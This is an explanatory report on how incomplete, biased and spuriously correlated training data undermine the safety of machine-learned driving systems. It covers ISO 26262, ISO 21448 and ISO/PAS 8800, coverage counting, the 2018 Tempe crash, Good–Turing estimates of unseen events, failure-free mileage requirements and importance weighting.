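# Incomplete data, biased data and mistaken causes in machine learning for safety-critical driving

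## How cars learn from data and how their safety is argued

Automated driving systems use sensors, software and controls to do part or all of the driving. Much of their software consists of machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from recorded examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These models find pedestrians and lane markings in camera images, predict where other road users will go and, increasingly, choose the car's path. A fault in the recordings can therefore cause a driving error, which is a safety problem that older car software did not have. Incomplete data leave out conditions that the car will meet. Biased data contain those conditions in distorted proportions or carry over undesirable patterns from the past. Data can also contain a correlation that a model mistakes for a cause.

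### Learning from labelled images and from drivers

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road, objects and people. Engineers usually build it by supervised learning. Human annotators draw a box around each object in an image and assign it a class, such as "pedestrian" or "truck"; the box and the class together are the label. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, takes the same image and produces boxes and classes of its own. A loss function turns the disagreement between output and label into a single number. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers that number, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. What it minimises is an average:

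average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the network's output and ℓ is the loss. The formula doesn't define a pedestrian, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average loss.

A driving policy is the learned function that chooses a path, speed or control command. Imitation learning trains it on recorded situations, each labelled with what an expert driver did next, such as the steering angle, the braking or the path over the following few seconds. These labels take little extra work to collect, since the driver produces them by driving. But they record the action without the reason for it, so braking for a red light and braking for a child beside the road can produce the same label. An end-to-end driving model is a single trained model that turns sensor data into a planned path, often with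 no separate perception stage that engineers could test by itself.

Developers divide their recordings into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They keep the test set aside to estimate how well the finished model will do on images it has not processed before. This estimate assumes that the test images and the images on the road are independent draws from the same source. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) consider such a sample very difficult to achieve for data as varied as road scenes. Wrong labels or overlap between the sets can distort the estimate further.

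### Examples in place of a specification

Safety engineering for cars developed around written specifications. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for electronic systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), follows a "V model". Engineers refine safety requirements step by step down to the software, check each step against the one before, then test from the software up to the whole vehicle. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the set of training examples replaces the written specification for a learned component.

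Machine learning is attractive for tasks where examples are easy to collect but nobody can write the specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to specify "pedestrian". An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out a person sitting in a wheelchair. Nearly every pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, but so are many other things.

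Salay and Czarnecki were troubled that a training set covers only the examples in it, whereas a rule covers every input that fits it, possibly infinitely many. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the model will produce suitably intermediate outputs, something the National Academies describe as inherently difficult for some algorithms. Successful training cannot count as verification, because training works by making the model agree with the examples.

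Salay and Czarnecki also roughly estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 becomes unusable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each group is unusable, even if engineers can read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, about three quarters of the verification methods are unusable, while testing is barely affected. Neural networks for perception tend to be unreadable and lack a specification, a combination Salay and Czarnecki did not score.

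They proposed that engineers write the strongest partial specification they can (for instance, that moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right must not change the classification) and add explicit requirements on the dataset. In 2018, when they made this proposal, the car industry had no published standard for machine learning. It has one now, but examples still take the place of rules, and the National Academies still call a specification by data "always incomplete".

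### Where the car must work, and how often things happen there

If the data act as the specification, someone has to decide what they should cover. The starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and times of day. An ODD might be motorways in daylight and good weather. ISO (2022) also includes the state of the system in the ODD, for example the range of its sensors.

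An operational design domain (ODD) is a coarse description that can list rain, dusk and junctions, but not every texture of wet asphalt under every street lamp. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that the ODD can guide where and when to record, but that the finer detail has to be captured without planning, by recording on real roads in varied conditions. They also distinguish the distribution of the ODD, meaning how often each kind of road, weather or road user occurs, from the distribution of the raw sensor data. For example, a new camera changes the distribution of the sensor data but not that of the ODD.

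Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the world changes. Electric scooters, for example, appeared after many datasets were recorded, and Abrecht and colleagues expect that a detector trained on such data will generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Shift can also arise because sensors age or because the training images came from a simulator. Even a change only in the proportions of rare and common cases can increase errors. Statistical learning tends to produce more errors on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones, so the error rate rises where the rare cases become common.

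Minimising the average loss can conflict with safety because the ordinary formula counts every example equally. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, often calculated as exposure multiplied by severity. In an invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 20 use wheelchairs. Detector A finds everybody except the 20 wheelchair users and scores 99.8%. Detector B misses 100 people, all of them far away on the pavement, and scores 99.0%. A has the better average, although it misses a whole group of people whom the car could kill, while B's errors may have no consequence if it finds the same people as the car gets closer.

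Developers can make training account for the severity of errors by giving grave errors a larger weight in the loss, or by including more examples of dangerous situations than occur in ordinary driving. The second method makes the data less like the operational design domain (ODD). Whether an imbalance in the dataset is a fault therefore depends on whether it helps or hinders a safety requirement. Adding data for neglected cases can also worsen performance on the others.

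### From an unfamiliar sign to a car that does not stop

A gap in a dataset does not cause harm by itself. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), models the steps between a weakness in a system and an accident, and Abrecht and colleagues extend this model back to the source of the weakness. Their example is a stop sign whose design is missing from the perception model's training data.

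The source of the problem, called a *safety concern*, is that the training set contained no similar signs. This leaves the model with a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that it cannot reliably recognise signs of this design. The insufficiency may have no effect for years, until the car approaches a junction with such a sign, which is the *triggering condition*. The perception system then detects no stop sign, or the wrong sign, which is an *output insufficiency*. If nothing else in the car compensates, the car drives into the junction without stopping, which is *hazardous behaviour*. Harm occurs only if somebody is also in the way and nobody can control the situation in time.

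Several things can keep a flaw in the data from causing an accident. For example, if the model confuses a new sign with another that also requires a stop, the car still stops and the error goes unnoticed. This is one reason a clean driving record is weak evidence that the data are sound.

ISO divides functional insufficiencies into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies, which are limits of technical capability. Its example of an insufficiency of specification is an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. This distinction is harder to draw for a learned model because the training images serve as its specification, and a sign listed in the engineers' written catalogue may be missing from those images.

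The term "safety concern" comes from Abrecht and colleagues, not from ISO 21448. They sort fourteen safety concerns into four categories by where each arises.

| Source | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | ODD impossible to specify in full detail; insufficient coverage of the ODD; distribution shift over time |
| Data and their preparation | Overlap between development sets; poor labels; bias in the data; mismatch between recorded and actual sensor data or surroundings |
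| The neural network | Side effects of design choices in training; unreliable estimates of uncertainty; brittleness, meaning large changes in output after small changes in input; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; performance measures that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

The paper's classification has separate entries for incomplete data and biased data, but none for mistaken causes. The closest entry is brittleness, for which the paper gives the example of a network that mistook a monkey for a person after someone pasted a guitar over the monkey. The National Academies, however, list spurious correlations separately and give the example of a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. The paper's classification also covers only perception, so it leaves out errors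 specific to a learned driving policy.

### The assurance case

Before a car goes on sale, somebody has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the claim might be that the car detects pedestrians at night well enough to avoid them, and the evidence might be its detection rate on 50,000 night-time images. The argument that this evidence supports the claim must include a reason to believe that the images resemble the conditions in which the car will drive at night. If the data are faulty, they may not resemble those conditions, and the claim can be false even though the detection rate is accurate.

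On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation centres on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the draft set no single pass mark for performance, so the assessment depends heavily on the quality of the safety argument.

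Three ISO documents divide the engineering work behind such a case. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the examples of a light detector that loses sensitivity and firmware that crashes. ISO 21448 deals with systems that are inadequate in design or capability even though nothing has broken, as when particles in the air scatter a sensor's signal. It explicitly includes insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. The data faults in this report fall mainly under ISO 21448, since a network that has never seen a certain sign is working as built. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI components, adds a lifecycle for datasets and centres on an assurance argument specific to each project. It leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to the other two documents. In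 an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), an analysis under ISO 21448 finds that a car cannot predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800 turns the finding into a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. ISO is also developing a full standard, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, has been in its work programme since October 2026.

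### One wheelchair user, three faults

A car's perception model might fail to detect a person in a wheelchair crossing a city street at night. This failure could have come about in three different ways.

A scene may be missing from the data. For example, the recordings might include wheelchair users by day and people walking at night, but no wheelchair users at night. Such data lack completeness, which is the extent to which data contain every condition and combination of conditions the model must handle. Checking for "wheelchair" and "night" separately would not reveal this gap.

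A scene can also be present in the data but rare. If the recording cars avoided the streets around a hospital, wheelchair users would make up a smaller share of the data than of the traffic. This is sampling bias, and it reduces representativeness, the match between proportions in the data and in the operational design domain (ODD). But real streets also have fewer wheelchair users than people on foot, so even a perfectly representative dataset would contain few of them, possibly too few to learn from, and training on average loss would give them little weight.

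In the last scenario, the data contain plenty of wheelchair users at night, but nearly all of them are on marked crossings, and the model has come to rely on the white stripes. It detects a person at the crossing but misses the same person fifty metres further on, where there are no stripes. This is a spurious correlation, because the stripes often appear near people but are not a feature of a person. The model would still score well on a test set from the same streets, because the stripes and the people appear together there too. To expose the mistake, engineers have to separate the two, for instance by altering the background of an image and checking whether the model still detects the person. Doubling the recordings from those streets would supply more of the rare cases and might fill in a missing combination, but the stripes would predict people as well as before.

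## Incomplete data: missing conditions and unforeseen events

A dataset with wheelchair users and night scenes but no wheelchair user at night is incomplete. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that completeness in ISO/PAS 8800 means covering the ordinary conditions of the ODD, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the sensor signal. One of the paper's examples of incomplete data has no night scenes, although the car must drive at night. Another has some images of obstacles close to the car, but too few to cover that condition.

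A large dataset can be incomplete. Suppose a developer has 1,200 photographs of each of 43 road signs, all taken on sunny days. These 51,600 images are balanced, meaning that every class has the same number of examples, but none of them shows rain. If the developer instead drives for a year and keeps every image, the share of images showing rain will match the share of driving done in rain. The data are then representative in that respect, but a sign that warns of a rare animal may appear only twice, both times in dry weather. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) therefore sets separate requirements for a road-sign detector's data. They must be balanced, with equal numbers of each sign, and complete, with samples of every viable combination of conditions.

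Developers can find known gaps in the data by counting. If they have listed heavy rain as a condition, for example, they can count the images that show it and see whether there are too few. Other gaps are unknown because nobody has listed the condition, and the best anyone can do beforehand is estimate how much is missing. ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into known and unknown. Abrecht and colleagues note that the standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring cars in the field for new ones.

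### Counting the known combinations

Hawkins wrote the road-sign example for BSI, the British standards body. It lists six features of the surroundings, and the detector must keep working as they vary.

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
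| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, the full grid has 43 × 1,728 = 74,304 cells. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images, so more than 22,000 cells would be empty even if no two images fell into the same cell. Images from ordinary driving would fall mostly into the cells for dry weather, normal light and an intact sign, so far more of the grid would be empty.

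Some of these combinations cannot occur, and the requirement covers only viable ones. A team might decide that dense fog hides the sun and therefore rules out glare. That removes 324 combinations and leaves 1,404, or 60,372 cells across all the signs, still more than the number of images. The exclusion is also a safety claim that could be wrong, because oncoming headlights can cause glare in fog.

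One image per combination would be weak evidence anyway. The example requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. A detector with a true rate of only 95% would find the sign in 59 independent images in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so demonstrating the rate at the usual 95% confidence level takes at least 59 images, with no misses. Demonstrating it separately in all 1,728 combinations would take at least 101,952 images of stop signs alone. Consecutive frames of one video would not help much, because they are nearly identical.

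Each added feature also multiplies the number of cells in the grid. Snow is not among the six features, and adding it with four levels would increase the grid from 74,304 cells to 297,216. No developer can fill such a grid by driving and waiting for every combination to occur. When the check in Hawkins's example found too few images with heavy rain, the remedy was to make artificial ones.

### Covering pairs of conditions

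A common compromise is to cover every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Software testers call this pairwise testing, and some researchers who test neural networks call it 2-projection coverage. The six features in the table form 183 pairs of levels, such as high rain with darkness or low fog with severe damage. Each image covers fifteen of these, one for each pair of features. About twenty well-chosen images per sign are enough to cover all 183. At least sixteen are needed, because rain and fog alone form sixteen pairs and each image can show only one of them.

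Covering every group of three conditions is stricter. There are 847 such groups, and covering them all takes at least 64 images per sign. Each increase in group size requires more images, up to the full 1,728 for groups of six.

The method comes from conventional software, where most known failures depend on one or two conditions. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network, whose output depends on many pixels at once. Pairwise coverage can also miss important combinations of three conditions. In Hawkins's example, domain experts asked for extra test images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light, a combination they considered especially hard. A pairwise set could cover every pair of these conditions with a partly hidden sign in fog by day, a partly hidden sign on a clear night and an unobstructed sign in fog at night, yet include no image that combines all three.

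A coverage score also doesn't measure how much data there is for each scenario. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, point out that a single data point is enough to mark a critical scenario as covered.

### Conditions missing from the list

A coverage score measures only the conditions on a chosen list. Sahu and Carlan measured pairwise coverage for RailSem19, a public dataset of 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams. The dataset contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the missing fog did not reduce the score. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the score of a model that marks out the track and its surroundings fell from 57.7% to 43.9% for overlap with the correct areas.

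They ran a similar test on a public collection of German road signs, which has 43 classes, as Hawkins's does. Their model missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added computer-generated snow. Real snow may increase the error rate by a different amount. Still, testing on the original images alone would not have revealed the increase, and neither would a pairwise score based on Hawkins's six features, which do not include snow.

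Experts can make the list less dependent on one team's memory. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking images of emergency vehicles against an ontology, a structured description of the kinds of thing in a domain and their properties. A second ontology describes variations in image quality. The comparison flags characteristics that are missing or rare in the dataset, but it cannot flag a kind of vehicle that the ontology leaves out.

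### The Tempe crash

A system's categories can also omit something its developers know happens. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had classified her. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the later classifications came from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

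| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
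| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a new object each time it reclassified her. Once a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, it predicted that she would travel along her lane. It did not predict that she would enter the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

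The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but doing so would not have fully solved the problem. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's speed and direction, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

These rules about goals and earlier positions were design decisions, as was the rule that suppressed hard braking for one second after the software detected an emergency. Uber had introduced the braking rule because of false alarms. The safety operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme. The perception software produced the classifications, but the NTSB, in its analysis of pedestrian detection, does not trace the errors to missing training data. The crash is therefore weak evidence that Uber's training set lacked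 people pushing bicycles, and much better evidence of a gap in the software's categories.

Uber had foreseen this kind of event. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from junctions. The operators' training had prepared them for it. A count of the pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles in Uber's recordings might have shown plenty of each. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. This fixed a rule and did not depend on new recordings.

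### Two ways to define a corner case

Engineers call rare and difficult situations corner cases, but they do not agree on a definition. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) describes an older scheme that sorts them by level. At the pixel level, part of an image may be overexposed. The domain level covers changes to the whole scene, such as fog or an unfamiliar location, and the object level covers things like an unfamiliar animal. A scene-level case has familiar objects in unusual numbers or places. A scenario-level case is difficult because of how events unfold, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car.

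Schmidt and colleagues object that the scheme's examples of anomalies reflect what people find difficult, regardless of what the training data contain. One version of the scheme lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that take over driving under certain conditions work only in traffic jams.

They propose a definition based on the training data. A new sample is a corner case if its probability under the distribution of the training data is close to zero:

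P(x, y) ≈ 0

In a *semantic* corner case, the scene looks familiar but contains an object unlike any in the training data. In a *covariate* corner case, the kinds of object are familiar, but the whole image looks different from the training data, for example because of fog. The same foggy street can be a corner case for one model and an ordinary scene for another, and it stops being a corner case once developers add enough foggy streets to the training data.

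This definition distinguishes gaps in the training data from danger. A child who runs out from behind a parked car is in great danger, but the scene is not a corner case if the training data contain many like it, whereas a scene with a harmless but unfamiliar piece of street furniture may be. Developers need to know about both dangerous scenes and gaps in the data, and a list of difficult examples tends to mix them together.

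The definition is hard to apply because almost every new photograph has a probability near zero when compared pixel by pixel. Schmidt and colleagues therefore have to compare images in a more abstract form. One of their methods measures how close a new image lies to the training images in the network's internal representation, which makes the check depend on what the network has learned. If a network represents wheelchair users much as it represents cyclists, the check could fail to flag a wheelchair user as unfamiliar. Similarly, according to Schmidt and colleagues, a familiar object in an unusual place behaves like an unknown object if the model relies on location, but is not a corner case if the model does not.

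### Estimating the share of events nobody has recorded

A detector of unfamiliar scenes has to wait until a scene arrives. Statisticians can estimate in advance how often new types of event will turn up, using a method that Alan Turing devised and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a fleet has recorded N events and sorted them into types, and that N₁ of these types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

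chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

This is because N₁ of the N events in the log are the only ones of their type. If the events are independent and their order does not matter, the most recent event is as likely as any other to be one of these, so the chance that its type was new when it arrived is about N₁/N. With a large log, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is almost the same.

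In a hypothetical log of 10,000 unusual events, a developer finds 200 types, 100 of which occurred only once. Dividing 100 by 10,000 gives an estimate that about one in a hundred future unusual events will be of a type that is not in the log. The number of types that occurred once is a better guide to what is missing than the total of 200, which may make the log look thorough.

The effect of more data depends on how fast new types keep appearing. Suppose that the number of types grows as the square root of the number of events:

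K(N) = c√N

The chance that the next event is new equals the rate at which the number of types is growing, which is the derivative of this function:

K′(N) = c / (2√N)

With c = 2, the formulas give 200 types and a 1% chance, as in the invented log. At one million events, there are 2,000 types and the chance is 0.1%. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the unseen share only tenfold, and another tenfold cut takes 100 million events.

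The square root is only an assumption. If the number of types grew as N to the power 0.8, 100 times more data would cut the unseen share by a factor of only 2.5. If there were 500 equally common types, a log of 10,000 events would almost certainly contain all of them. To help tell these situations apart, a developer can calculate the Good–Turing estimate, N₁/N, at several points during data collection and see how fast it falls.

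The estimate has weaknesses when applied to driving. A thousand frames from one encounter with a loose horse should count as one event, because counting them separately would make N far too large. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the types. If "animal on road" is one type, the first horse after a hundred dogs does not count as new. The estimate also does not account for severity, so a new kind of litter counts as much as a new kind of pedestrian.

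### What failure-free miles can prove

If an event has a probability p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This is known as the rule of three. It also implies that after n miles without an event, one can say with 95% confidence that the event's rate is below 3/n. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the rule to calculate how many miles automated cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have had to drive 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have taken about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

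The benchmark has changed little. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the requirement 272 million miles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that deaths fell by another 2.5% in the first half of 2026. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives the rate for those six months as 1.02, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles, because it takes more miles to show that a machine matches safer human drivers.

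Google's automated cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo is adding about 50 million miles a quarter, enough to cover 272 million in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock expected fleets to need decades or longer, but this is no longer true of their minimum.

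That minimum assumes no deaths. At the 2025 rate, one death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, and two raise it to about 570 million. The requirement also depends on which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The national rate includes every road death, whoever caused it, so a strict comparison would have to include this death.

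The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a robotaxi in a city, because it covers rural roads, motorways and motorcycles. TRIP reports 28 deaths per 100 million miles for motorcyclists in 2024, against 0.78 for people in passenger cars. Kalra and Paddock note that leaving out motorcycles would lower the benchmark and so increase the miles needed. Software updates make it even harder to accumulate enough miles, because miles from the old version count towards the new one only if there is reason to think the update has not introduced a fault.

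Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the 2025 death rate, that would take 8.7 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's present pace. Tesla's cars had recorded more than that by early 2026, over 9 billion miles according to Abbaspour and colleagues, but a human was supervising, so those miles measure the safety of the car and its driver together.

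Common events take far less data to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's own claim of a 95% reduction in serious crashes. These figures are good evidence about the conditions in which Waymo drives most, but much weaker evidence about conditions that have hardly occurred.

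By the rule of three, a type of event that has never occurred in 200 million miles could still happen as often as once every 67 million miles. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, based on TRIP's figures for deaths and the death rate. If automated cars did all that driving under the same conditions, this type of event could happen up to 50,000 times a year.

### Whether fleets can collect their way out

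The main industrial answer to incomplete data is a loop that engineers call a data engine or data flywheel. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, software flags mistakes in the deployed model's output or in the labels, annotators relabel those cases, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. A larger fleet encounters rare events sooner.

Tesla and Waymo collect and use driving data differently. Tesla draws on customers' cars and is aiming for 10 billion supervised miles as its threshold for safe driving without supervision. At Waymo, a separate model called the Critic searches data from driverless miles for poor driving. Developers then put the difficult cases into a simulator, where the driving model is trained on them. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving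 a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but supervised data are incomplete, because once the driver takes over, the recording no longer shows what the software would have done next.

The best published evidence that scale improves driving models comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving to predict the movements of other road users and plan the car's own path. The models' error fell as a power law, so each doubling of the computing power used in training reduced it by about the same proportion. Larger training runs also improved driving in simulation, where the model's actions affected what happened next. The most efficient way to use more computing power was to increase model size about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data.

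In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a researcher in automated vehicle safety, objected to reliance on mileage. He argued that developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on, because surprises may have a heavy tail. This means that very rare types are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of all surprises. Abrecht and colleagues also identify heavy tails as a particular challenge in covering the ODD.

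How much risk engineers can remove by fixing the surprises a fleet records depends on how many types of surprise there are. Suppose two hypothetical fleets each drive 200 million miles and meet one dangerous surprise per million miles, so each records about 200. The first fleet's surprises come from ten types, each of which occurs once per ten million miles. The fleet meets each type about twenty times, and once its engineers have fixed all ten, no surprises remain. The second fleet's surprises come from 100,000 types, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. Nearly all of its 200 surprises are of different types, and fixing every one removes only about 0.2% of the risk.

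The second calculation assumes that each fix works for only one type, which is the main point of disagreement. A rule written for one kind of fallen load may not help with another. A learned model might do better, because training on 200 strange obstacles could teach it to avoid obstacles unlike any of them. Waymo's scaling results are encouraging but do not settle the question, because they report average performance, which can keep improving while the model fails on types too rare to affect it. A smooth power law is also compatible with a heavy tail, as the square-root example shows.

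A developer's own records can help distinguish the two positions. If data collection is closing the gap, failures should mostly repeat known types, N₁/N should fall quickly, and the fleet should encounter few new types when it enters another city. If the tail is heavy, a growing share of the remaining failures should be unique, and each repair should bring a smaller gain than the last. A low overall crash rate is consistent with both positions. Individual failures can also mislead. For instance, Waymo's 2025 recall over cars that passed stopped school buses concerned a widely anticipated situation.

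A flywheel also depends on detecting the failure. If the Critic and the car both misclassify a person as a road sign, the case may never reach the annotators. Koopman recommended that cars detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe even if they cannot interpret it. For example, a car that slows down for any unidentified object in its lane does not need a training example of each one.

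### Datasets of rare scenes

Researchers have also begun to collect rare scenes on purpose. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) selected 1,500 real road scenes with unusual objects from more than 30 categories. Object detectors trained on large, standard driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these scenes, where recall is the share of the objects present that a detector finds. A detector designed to find unfamiliar objects was also unreliable. These results come from 2022 models and should not be used to judge current ones, but they show that a detector could score well on common objects and still do badly on uncommon ones.

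*WOD-E2E*, a later dataset from Xu and colleagues at Waymo (2025), tests driving decisions with 4,021 short recordings, about 12 hours in total, of situations that each make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Human raters scored several possible paths for the car, and a model earns a high score if its path is close to one they rated highly. In *Poutine*, Rowe and colleagues (2025) took a network that had already learned from images and text and trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of these rare scenes. An early version scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, almost the same as the path the human driver had taken. The final version won Waymo's 2025 competition with 7.99 on the test scenes.

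This result counts against the simplest version of the heavy-tail argument. A model reached nearly human scores in rare situations after less than a hundred hours of driving data, so it cannot have needed a large dataset for each type of situation. But the training and test scenes came from the same selection by Waymo, which could only include situations it recognised as rare. The score therefore measures performance on known kinds of rare situations.

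Developers can use simulation to add dangerous scenes to a dataset without waiting for them to happen. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of Adver-City, a synthetic dataset that recreates hazardous road layouts from accident reports and adds intense glare and heavy fog. Its designers can produce as many foggy junctions as they want, but they can include only conditions they have thought of, and accident reports cover only the kinds of accident that have already happened.

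## Sampling bias and historical bias

A dataset has sampling bias if it represents driving conditions in the wrong proportions, even if it includes every condition the car will meet. Even with the right proportions, it can have historical bias if it records driving that no car should copy.

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the data and the ODD caused by how developers collected or selected the data. Historical bias is an undesirable pattern of past behaviour or conditions that is present even in accurate, well-sampled data. If developers could go back and record every journey in the ODD over the same period, the data would match the ODD and any sampling bias would disappear, but any historical bias would remain and would only be measured more precisely.

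Incompleteness is a separate fault from bias, although some researchers merge the two. Vonderhaar and colleagues, for example, call a dataset biased if it represents only some of the characteristics of its domain. The two faults need different remedies. Developers can correct wrong proportions by giving some examples more weight, but weighting cannot add night images to a dataset that has none.

| Fault | Example | Reweighting towards the ODD | Recording more, without distortion |
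|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 5% night images for a car that does half its driving at night | Helps if there are enough night images | Cures it |
| Incompleteness | No night images | No effect | Cures it once night images arrive |
| Historical bias | Most drivers roll through stop signs | No effect | No effect |

### Correcting the proportions

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If 95% of the test data come from daytime, its overall error is:

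0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

An operator then uses it in a service that does half its driving at night:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

The error has almost quadrupled, although the detector is the same and both of its error rates were accurate.

The standard correction is importance weighting. Each example gets a weight equal to its share of the ODD divided by its share of the data:

w(x) = p_ODD(x) / p_data(x)

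corrected error = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here a day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a night image gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. With 950 day images and 50 night images, the detector should make about 9.5 errors by day and 5 at night. The weighted total is 0.53 × 9.5 + 10 × 5, or about 55 errors per 1,000 images, which is the correct 5.5%.

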